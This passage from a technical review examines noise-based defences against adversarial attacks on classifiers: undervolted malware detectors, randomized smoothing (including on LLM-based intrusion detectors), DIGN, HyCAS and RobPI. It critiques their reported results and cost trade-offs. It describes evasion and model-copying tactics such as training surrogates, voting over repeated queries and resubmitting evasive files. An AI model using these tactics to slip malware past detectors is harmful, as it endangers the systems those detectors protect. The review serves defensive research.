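| 0 | 12.5 | 90.0 | 83.2 | 94.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14.0 | 64.8 | 63.1 | 74.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15.2 | 22.9 | 29.6 | 30.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 39.8 | 51.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80.7 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 79.2 |

All three attacks succeed least often at a fault rate of 1 in 100,000. At higher rates, errors on attack images rise again, but so do errors on unmodified images. Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, errors rise by 9 percentage points on unmodified images, 13 on C&W images, 10 on PGD images and 20 on HopSkipJump images. The rise on unmodified images accounts for most of the rise for C&W and PGD, but less than half of it for HopSkipJump. Some HopSkipJump images had fallen just short of the boundary, and the faults may have pushed some of these across.

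At the highest fault rate, the network mislabels attack images slightly less often than unmodified ones. An attack is unlikely to make images easier to classify, so the two error rates may come from different sets of images. Either way, there is no evidence that the attack still adds to the errors at this fault rate.

The paper also gives results for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but these look unreliable. At four of the five fault rates, accuracy under HopSkipJump is exactly 8.87 percentage points lower than under C&W, and accuracy under PGD is exactly 0.06 points higher than under C&W. Separate attacks on a randomly varying network are unlikely to produce such constant differences.

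### Are the low transfer rates plausible?

A transfer rate of 5.85% is surprisingly low, even for a noisy detector. In the previous section's one-dimensional model with symmetric noise, any input past the average boundary has at least a 50% chance of evading detection. So if the attacker had sent the same files that evaded the exact detector 84% of the time, the transfer rate would have been at least 42%.

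There are several possible reasons for the larger drop:

- The attacker made new files on a worse copy, and many of them may have fallen short of the detector's average boundary.
- The detector makes many decisions while a program runs. If one alarm is enough, this works like the repeated looks in the previous section.
- Curved boundaries can make noise more effective than the model predicts. On CIFAR-10, errors under C&W fell from 90% to 22.9% although the attacker had a perfect copy of the exact network.
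- The faults may push the detector towards answering "malware" more often.

Testing attacks built on the exact detector against the faulty one would show how much of the drop comes from the worse copies. Islam and colleagues report such a test for images but not for malware.

#### Ordinary misses

The exact detector misses 7.4% of unmodified malware. Five of the six transfer rates at a fault rate of 0.1 are lower, so the faulty detector seems to miss a smaller share of malware modified to evade it than the exact detector does of unmodified malware.

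The faults should make the detector miss more unmodified malware. Islam and colleagues report that both misses and false alarms increase with the fault rate. If the entire two-point loss in accuracy came from missed malware, the miss rate would rise by 2.4 points, because malware makes up five sixths of the programs. The faulty detector would then miss between 7.4% and 9.8% of unmodified malware. The highest of the six transfer rates, 9.7%, is within that range.

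The net transfer rate would therefore be close to zero or negative. The noise may have made the attack useless, or the test may have left out malware that the detector already missed. The files that fooled the surrogate may also have been easier to detect than malware in general. Checking these explanations would require the faulty detector's miss rate on the unmodified versions of the same files.

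Ordinary misses could also explain a large part of the rise at higher fault rates. At a fault rate of 0.4, accuracy is about 10 points lower than with exact arithmetic. If missed malware caused all of that loss, the detector would miss about 19% of unmodified malware, and an attack with no effect would appear to transfer at the same rate.

#### False alarms

A detector that labels every program as malware would be 83.3% accurate on this data, since 3,000 of the 3,600 programs are malicious. No attack would evade it, but it would flag every legitimate program.

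The faulty detector is about 91% accurate, so it isn't that extreme. But legitimate programs make up only a sixth of the data, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms. If the two-point loss in accuracy came entirely from legitimate programs, the false alarm rate would rise from 7% to 19%. A detector that resisted evasion by flagging that many legitimate programs would be annoying to use.

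Arithmetic errors may not push the detector towards one answer. In *Silent Blindness*, Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in 140 hardware malware detectors, one fault at a time. In the family that includes neural networks and linear models, 14.3% of the faults on average reduced the share of malware caught by at least five percentage points. Another 16.3% raised the false alarm rate by at least five points without causing such a drop, so the two kinds of harm were about equally common. These faults were permanent and affected stored values as well as calculations, so they may not behave like random multiplication errors.

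### Copies that are worse than they need to be

The fidelity figures at a fault rate of 0.1 are low enough to suggest that the attacker could do much better.

The exact detector is wrong on 7.3% of programs and the faulty one on about 9.3%. Because there are only two labels, the two detectors disagree only when one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 16.6% of programs. A perfect copy of the exact detector would therefore agree with the faulty one on at least 83.4% of programs. The neural network trained on separate programs agreed with the faulty detector on only 75.5%.

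A program that always answered "malware" would agree with the faulty detector between 76% and 80% of the time, assuming the test set has the same mix as the full data. Five of the six surrogates did no better than that. The sixth, the neural network trained on the detector's own programs, agreed with the detector 86% of the time.

Such poor copies are hard to explain by noise in the labels. If the faults are as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, a two-point loss of accuracy means only about 2% of labels change. The surrogates may have memorized the wrong labels, since the attacker in the 2023 paper trained on only about 1,200 programs. There is also some doubt about the experiment itself, because the preprint describes splitting the data into four parts and the 2023 paper describes three, yet the fidelity figures for the neural surrogates are the same in both.

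An attacker could avoid the noisy labels by training a surrogate on the true ones. Attackers usually know which of their own programs are malicious, and the exact detector, a small network, learned the task with over 92% accuracy. If the surrogate were equally accurate, it would agree with the faulty detector at least 83.4% of the time, by the same calculation as above.

The attacker could also take a majority vote over repeated queries, which restored transfer in the spiking-network study. No version of *Stochastic-HMDs* reports this attack, although repeating queries is an obvious response to a detector whose answers vary randomly.

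They also don't report what happens when the attacker submits the same evasive program more than once. If every program has a 5.85% chance of evading detection each time, rather than a few always getting through, a program submitted 20 times has a 70% chance of getting through at least once.

### From simulated faults to a real processor

Multiplication errors were much rarer on the real processor than in the simulation. Islam and colleagues counted how many multiplications it took to see one error at different voltages. It took a billion at 107 mV below normal and 100,000 at 115 mV below, the lowest voltage in that test.

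The detector needs about 2,550 multiplications per decision, 50 for each of the 50 hidden units and another 50 for the output. At one error per 100,000 multiplications, it would make one error about every 39 decisions. If a fault rate of 0.1 means that a tenth of all multiplications are wrong, it would make about 255 errors per decision.

The malware papers describe the fault rate as the rate of errors in the results of arithmetic operations, but don't specify whether it counts wrong results or wrong bits. It may also mean something different in *SecureVolt*, so the two rates may not be comparable. The image classifier in *SecureVolt* becomes almost useless at a rate of 1 in 1,000, while the malware detector loses only two points of accuracy at a rate nominally a hundred times higher. The difference is probably partly because the image networks are much larger and errors build up over several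 layers.

Lower voltages produce more errors, but lowering the voltage too far makes the whole computer freeze. In the 2023 paper, Islam and colleagues plot how often each bit of the product is wrong at 130 mV below normal, on a scale that goes up to about 0.06%. With 55 bits that can change, at most about 3% of multiplications would be wrong. That is closer to the simulated rate but still well below 10%, and it comes from a run at a lower clock speed.

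In the preprint, Islam and colleagues give this as one reason they measured only memory use, speed and power on the real processor. The other was that they couldn't tell whether an error came from a calculation or from memory. Their attacks therefore show what random errors of a certain kind would do, but not that a working processor can produce enough of them.

#### Other hardware

Later work from the same group casts more doubt on this. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) ran trained image classifiers on a graphics processor undervolted to the lowest voltage at which it stayed stable. Accuracy was almost the same as at normal voltage. Nearly all the errors affected a number's digits rather than its scale, so they were too small to change the network's answer.

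An undervolted detector on such hardware would have an almost fixed boundary, so the noise would give it little protection. Omidi and colleagues therefore use low voltage only during training and run the trained network at normal voltage.

Other devices may produce larger errors. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) reports that a similar defence works on different devices, but that its effectiveness depends on the errors each one makes.

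#### Practical limits

Islam and colleagues list several limits of their detector. Each device needs its own calibration because the same voltage causes different errors on different chips. Temperature also affects the errors, so the system has to keep adjusting the voltage as the chip warms or cools. Networks that work with numbers very close to zero get no protection because the lowest bits of a product never change.

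The low voltage must not affect other programs either. Islam and colleagues suggest running the detector on its own processor core, or lowering the voltage only while the detector is working. The operator also has to stop malware from switching the defence off by resetting the voltage, so they propose running the detector in a protected environment such as SGX. But Intel responded to undervolting attacks on SGX with an update that disables software control of the voltage, which the defence would need. Other parties can use SGX to verify that the update is in place.

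An operator could instead add the errors in software, as the simulation does. Islam and colleagues find that generating pseudorandom noise after each multiplication makes the detector about four times slower and increases its energy use nearly sixfold. They present this as an argument for undervolting, but a decision would still take only about 30 microseconds. Adding the errors in software would also let the operator set the fault rate exactly, without calibrating each chip or risking a crash.

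## What moving the boundary costs in clean accuracy

An operator who can set a detector's noise exactly still has to decide how much to use, because noise also causes errors on ordinary files. An accurate detector can't change its output often on ordinary files, but it can on attack files, so the loss of clean accuracy depends on where the boundary moves.

### Accurate versions mostly agree

A victim classifier whose boundary moves can be treated as a set of classifiers, one for each position of the boundary. If two of them each mislabel at most a fraction e of ordinary inputs, they disagree on at most a fraction 2e of those inputs, because at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree.

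If two versions of a classifier are each wrong on 3% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 6%, and they reach 6% only if they are never wrong on the same input. A defender who wants the two versions to disagree on 20% of ordinary inputs must therefore accept an error rate that averages at least 10% across them.

#### Inputs outside the bound

The bound covers only the kind of inputs used to measure e. Attack inputs may never occur naturally, so two versions that agree on every ordinary input could still disagree on every attack input. Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks came close to this. They agreed on every unmodified image, but most attack images made for one network did not fool the other.

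In principle, then, a defender could move the boundary only where attack inputs lie and lose no clean accuracy, but noise in a network's weights or arithmetic moves it in other places too. An attacker can also aim for regions where legitimate files are common, as Biggio and colleagues did. Moving the boundary to catch an attack input there also flags the legitimate files around it.

### Copying a randomised classifier

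Accuracy also limits how well noise can prevent copying. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, consider a defender who picks one of several versions at random for each query. The defender uses version i with probability pᵢ, and versions i and j disagree on a share Δᵢⱼ of ordinary inputs. Vorobeychik and Li prove that, with enough labelled queries, an attacker can train a surrogate whose error, measured against the victim's answers, is at most

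minᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ·Δᵢⱼ

plus an amount that shrinks towards zero as the queries increase. The formula is the error of an attacker who copies a single version i perfectly. That copy is wrong only when the victim uses another version that disagrees with it, and the attacker picks the version for which this happens least often. Since no two versions disagree on more than twice the worst version's error, the surrogate's error can't exceed that either.

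For two versions, the formula gives exactly the error of the best surrogate. If the victim uses two versions equally often and they disagree on 5% of inputs, the best surrogate differs from the victim 2.5% of the time. With more versions, a surrogate's error can be lower than the formula gives. Suppose a victim uses three versions equally often, and each is wrong on a different 3% of inputs. Any two disagree on 6%, so the formula gives 4%. But a surrogate that gives the majority answer is always right, so it differs from the victim only when the victim is wrong, which is 3% of the time.

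The same argument applies to any noisy victim. A surrogate that has learned the true labels agrees with the victim whenever the victim is right, so its fidelity is at least as high as the victim's clean accuracy. An accurate noisy victim can therefore be copied well, at least on ordinary inputs. The theorem assumes the attacker can use a training method as good as the defender's, and it doesn't give the number of queries a real attack would take.

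Islam and colleagues cite this theorem in their preprint to argue that the undervolted detector is provably harder to copy. They are right in the sense that no surrogate can match random answers every time. But they present the formula as a lower limit on the surrogate's error, and the example shows that this is wrong for three or more versions.

Vorobeychik and Li also tested copying on spam filters. They split the features of the Enron emails into two groups, trained a filter on each, and switched between the filters at random. This made copying less accurate, but the advantage faded as the defender trained on more emails, because the filters became more accurate and therefore more alike.

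#### Whether to switch at all

Suppose version 1 is wrong on 4% of inputs and version 2 on 2%, and they disagree on 5%. Using them equally often costs one percentage point of accuracy compared with always using version 2, and it gives the best surrogate an error of 2.5%. If β is the weight the defender puts on the surrogate's error and 1 − β the weight on the victim's own error, equal use is better when

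5%·β > 2%·(1 − β)

or when β is above about 29%. Below that, the defender should use only version 2. An uneven mixture is never better than both of these options, because both errors change in proportion to how often the victim uses version 1, up to half the time.

Vorobeychik and Li then consider an attacker who crafts an input that is certain to fool one of the versions. Using the versions equally often is again the best defence, but the attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 97.5% in the example. They conclude that more accurate classifiers do worse under such an attack because they disagree with each other less. Against an attacker who tampers with many inputs indiscriminately, the defender should usually use only the more accurate version.

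The 97.5% figure depends on the assumption that the two versions disagree as rarely on attack inputs as on ordinary ones. The digit networks disagreed on most attack inputs, so this assumption can make the transfer estimate much too high.

### False alarms and misses

Clean accuracy counts false alarms and missed malware equally, although they do different amounts of harm and one is usually much more common. Suppose one program in 1,000 is malicious. If the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%, the operator gets about 30 false alarms per malicious program instead of 10. If the detector catches 90% of the malware, the share of alarms that are real falls from 8% to 3%, while clean accuracy falls only from 99% to 97%.

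Misses hardly affect accuracy in this setting because only about one program in a thousand is malicious. A detector that never raises an alarm misses all the malware and is still 99.9% accurate. Most programs in the undervolted detector's test data were malicious, so its two-point loss of accuracy is a poor guide to how much the same noise would reduce accuracy in use.

The limit of 2e on disagreement also applies to each class separately. If every version of a detector has a false alarm rate of at most 1% and a miss rate of at most 10%, two versions can disagree on up to 20% of malicious programs but only 2% of legitimate ones. In practice, the limit on false alarms is likely to be stricter.

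A defender can also randomise the threshold instead of the classifier's arithmetic. Lisý et al. (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, argue that the usual choice of a single threshold that minimises the cost of errors is optimal only if no attacker is trying to avoid detection. In their analysis, picking randomly among several thresholds forces a rational attacker to use less effective attacks and substantially lowers the expected cost. Each threshold has a known false alarm rate, so the defender can directly control how randomising affects false alarms.

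### One noisy answer or a vote over many

A noisy victim can return a single random answer or the most common of many. Returning the most common answer makes the boundary almost fixed again, but it allows a guarantee that no small change to the input can alter the result.

The best-known method is randomized smoothing. A classifier labels many copies of an input x, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to its features, and the smoothed classifier returns the most likely label. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if this label has a probability p above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within a distance of

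σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used in the one-dimensional model. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

An attack of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the boundary is straight and at right angles to the move, and the probability of the original label falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Within that distance, no attack, transferred or not, can change the smoothed classifier's label, even if the attacker has a perfect copy, though the label may still be wrong.

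According to the second formula, an attack of length 0.2 can lower the probability of the original label to 69% when σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9. A vote over enough noisy copies still returns that label, but a single noisy answer would differ from it 31% of the time, compared with 10% without an attack.

Smoothing doesn't move a straight boundary. In the two-feature malware detector, the malicious program at (9, 2) has a margin of 2.0. With σ = 1, its noisy copies stay on the malicious side 97.7% of the time, so the guaranteed distance is Φ⁻¹(0.977), which is also 2.0. A neural network's margin has no simple formula, so smoothing provides a guaranteed distance that would otherwise be hard to calculate. It can also smooth out places where the boundary comes unusually close to an input.

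#### What more noise costs

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary smoothing with the paper's own method, HyCAS, which also adds noise inside the network. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each method labels correctly with a guarantee at the stated distance. At distance 0, this is clean accuracy.

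| Method | σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 0.25 | 75.3 | 60.2 | 43.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Smoothing | 0.5 | 65.2 | 54.1 | 41.3 | 32.4 | 23.2 |
| HyCAS | 0.25 | 85.4 | 70.1 | 56.7 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| HyCAS | 0.5 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 54.8 | 44.3 | 36.8 |

With ordinary smoothing, doubling the noise lowers clean accuracy by ten points. It also leaves fewer images with a guarantee at short distances, but more at distances of 0.75 and beyond. On a set of face photographs, raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 lowers clean accuracy from 92.8% to 81.4% and raises the share of images with a guarantee at distance 1 from 0 to 18.8%.

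These distances are small compared with those of the attacks in earlier sections. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by 1.74.

HyCAS has a better trade-off in the table, but its guarantee needs checking. The guarantee depends on a limit on how much the network can magnify a change to its input. The main text states that each block can double a change, and that a stack of blocks can't do more than double it. In general the factors multiply, so ten blocks could magnify a change 1,024 times.

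### Smoothing against transferred attacks

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, tested smoothing on two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, trained to detect network attacks by classifying text descriptions of connections. Li added noise only to features that a remote attacker can set, such as packet sizes and port numbers. An attacker can set 14 of the 25 features in the CIC-IDS-2018 traffic dataset and 25 of the 82 in HIKARI-2021.

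Smoothing worked poorly on models trained without noise. At σ = 0.25, they correctly labeled only 14% to 57% of connections with a guaranteed distance of at least 0.05, depending on the model and the data. Adding two noisy copies of each training example raised the share to between 68% and 100%. On a third collection, the share was at most 10% with two copies, but four copies raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for the other. On CIC-IDS-2018, however, four copies lowered one model's share from 76% to 61%.

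With suitable training, adding more noise reduced accuracy only slightly. LLaMA3-8B was about 84% accurate on CIC-IDS-2018 with ordinary training and no smoothing. With smoothing, it was 82% accurate at σ = 0.25, 81% at 0.5 and 78% at 1. Qwen3-8B was 100% accurate on HIKARI-2021 at all three levels. The evaluation used only 160 connections from CIC-IDS-2018 and 120 from HIKARI-2021, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

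Li tested transfer by making attacks on a different type of surrogate, the tree-based model XGBoost, and sending them to a smoothed detector that voted over 20 noisy copies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, excluding connections the detector already misclassified. The attack size is the largest change to any one feature.

| Traffic | Attack size | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
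|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.05 | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 19.1 | 8.6 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Smoothing cut the success rate by about half or more in every case. But few of the attacks worked even without smoothing, so this was not a hard test. The attack follows gradients, which a tree-based model doesn't have, so the attack must have used an approximation that may have weakened it. A vote over only 20 copies can also change by chance when a connection is close to the boundary, so some of the remaining successes may not be due to the attack.

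The guarantee covers only part of this result. Changing all 14 features by 0.05 moves a connection by 0.19, and on CIC-IDS-2018 the two models' labels were both correct and guaranteed at that distance for 69% and 55% of connections. Changing the features by 0.15 moves a connection by 0.56, but with σ = 0.25 and the 200 votes Li used to calculate the guarantees, the guaranteed distance can't exceed 0.46 even if all the votes agree. The protection against larger changes was therefore observed for only one attack method, and a stronger method might succeed with changes of the same size.

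### Attempts at a better trade-off

Two methods from 2026, DIGN and HyCAS, reportedly give much better resistance to attack with little or no loss of clean accuracy. DIGN, by Ye and colleagues, returns a single noisy answer. The table compares each method with an adversarially trained network that doesn't use it. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a strong attack at ε = 8/255, in percent.

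| Method | Images | Adversarial training alone | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGN | CIFAR-10 | 82.2 / 47.0 | 82.3 / 76.1 |
| DIGN | CIFAR-100 | 56.7 / 23.2 | 52.7 / 46.2 |
| DIGN | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 47.6 / 15.4 | 42.3 / 35.5 |
| HyCAS | Chest X-rays | 89.1 / 74.2 | 89.5 / 86.9 |
| HyCAS | Tissue samples | 92.2 / 76.3 | 91.3 / 88.2 |
| HyCAS | Skin lesions | 75.2 / 54.2 | 74.6 / 65.8 |
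| HyCAS | Retinas | 78.2 / 58.3 | 77.6 / 71.8 |

DIGN doesn't lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it lowers it by four to five points on the two datasets with more classes. HyCAS lowers it by at most one point. HyCAS's clean accuracy on skin lesions is 74.6% in these results and up to 97.2% in the tests of its guarantee, so the two sets of results must come from different set-ups and don't describe a single trade-off.

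*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (2024) notes that attacks that average over the noise easily break most defences that alter the input at random, and that the randomness also makes a model harder to train. These problems are connected because training a model to give the same answer despite the noise restores its clean accuracy, but may also stop its answers to attack inputs from varying, in which case the noise no longer protects it.

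Ye and colleagues give an example of this. When they trained a whole network with noise from the start, it was 84.2% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 46.0% accurate under attack, about the same as adversarial training without noise. DIGN without its image filter was 83.0% accurate on clean images and 70.0% accurate under attack. It partly avoids the problem because its gradients vary with the noise even when its answers don't.

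When the attack averaged over 30 noise draws instead of 5, DIGN's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 68.7% without the filter and from 80.5% to 79.7% with it. The HyCAS figures are weaker evidence because the main text describes attacks with many steps and restarts but doesn't mention averaging over the noise.

#### Noise in the output scores

RobPI, a third method, protects services that classify encrypted inputs. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *RobPI*, add normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of the victim's output scores. If the gap between the two highest scores is G, the chance that the noise reverses their order is

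1 − Φ(G / (σ·√2))

With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.5, this is 0.02%, so the label almost never changes. The same formula gives the chance that noise misleads an attacker who compares the scores before and after a small change to the input. If the change moves a score by 0.01, the noise makes it appear to move the wrong way 47% of the time. Noise that rarely changes a label can therefore still hide the effect of each step of the attack.

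On CIFAR-10, the best version of RobPI had a clean accuracy of 74.6%. The attack succeeded on 8.1% of images when the attacker targeted a chosen class and on 36.6% when any wrong class would do. Without the defence, both success rates were about 94%. An adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of only 67.9%, and the attack succeeded on 13.8% of images for a chosen class and 50.9% for any wrong class. The attacker could make at most 300 queries per image when targeting a chosen class and 100 otherwise.

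Repeating queries within the same limit raised the success rates to as much as 16.5% and 45.2%. Xue and colleagues propose countering this with noise whose average isn't zero, and report that the attack then succeeded less often. It isn't clear why this would work, because a constant added to the same score every time cancels out when the attacker compares two queries.

RobPI's good trade-off probably doesn't extend to transferred attacks, because an attacker with a surrogate doesn't need to measure small changes in the victim's scores. If the noise rarely changes a label, it has little effect on the surrogate's training labels and rarely stops an attack input that gives the wrong class a clear lead. The main results for DIGN and HyCAS also come from attacks run directly on the defended model, so they don't show how well either method resists attacks developed on a trained copy.

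### Choosing a noise level

The best noise level depends on the data, so a defender has to measure it. Ye and colleagues got the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and both weaker and stronger noise did worse. On Tiny-ImageNet they used 0.2. Xue and colleagues suggest adjusting the noise to keep errors on unmodified inputs within a chosen limit, but this doesn't show whether the noise protects against attacks.

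A defender can compare noise levels by adding up the expected losses from false alarms, ordinary misses and successful attacks at each level. Suppose a detector checks a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious, and attackers have modified 100 of those 1,000. In the one-dimensional model, legitimate files have a margin of 2.5, unmodified malware has a margin of 2, and attack inputs have a depth of 0.5. Each missed malicious file counts as 100 false alarms, and the total below is measured in false alarms.

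| σ | False alarms | Unmodified malware missed | Successful attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 8,400 |
| 1 | 6,200 | 20 | 69 | 15,200 |
| 2 | 105,500 | 143 | 60 | 125,800 |

A little noise is best here. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 stops another 15 attacks, but it causes thousands of false alarms and misses 20 more unmodified files. If the attack inputs fell half a unit short of the boundary, it would be best to add no noise, because σ = 0.5 would let 16 of them through. If every attacker could try 20 times, almost all the attacks at depth 0.5 would succeed at any of these noise levels, so adding noise would not help.

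The measured curves therefore have to reflect what a capable attacker would do. At each noise level, the tester should train a new surrogate, with and without voting over repeated queries, and craft both attacks that barely cross the boundary and attacks that go well past it. The tester should submit each attack input and its unmodified original several times.

The defender should also compare adding noise with changing the threshold. In the example, shifting the boundary by 1 without noise would catch all 100 attacks and cause no false alarms, at least until the attackers copied the new boundary. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* describes the standard rule for setting a threshold, which weighs the harm of each type of error by how common each class is. If one file in 1,000 is malicious and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, raising the false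 alarm rate by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it lowers the miss rate by about ten percentage points. The same test applies to noise, with the attack inputs counted among the malicious files.
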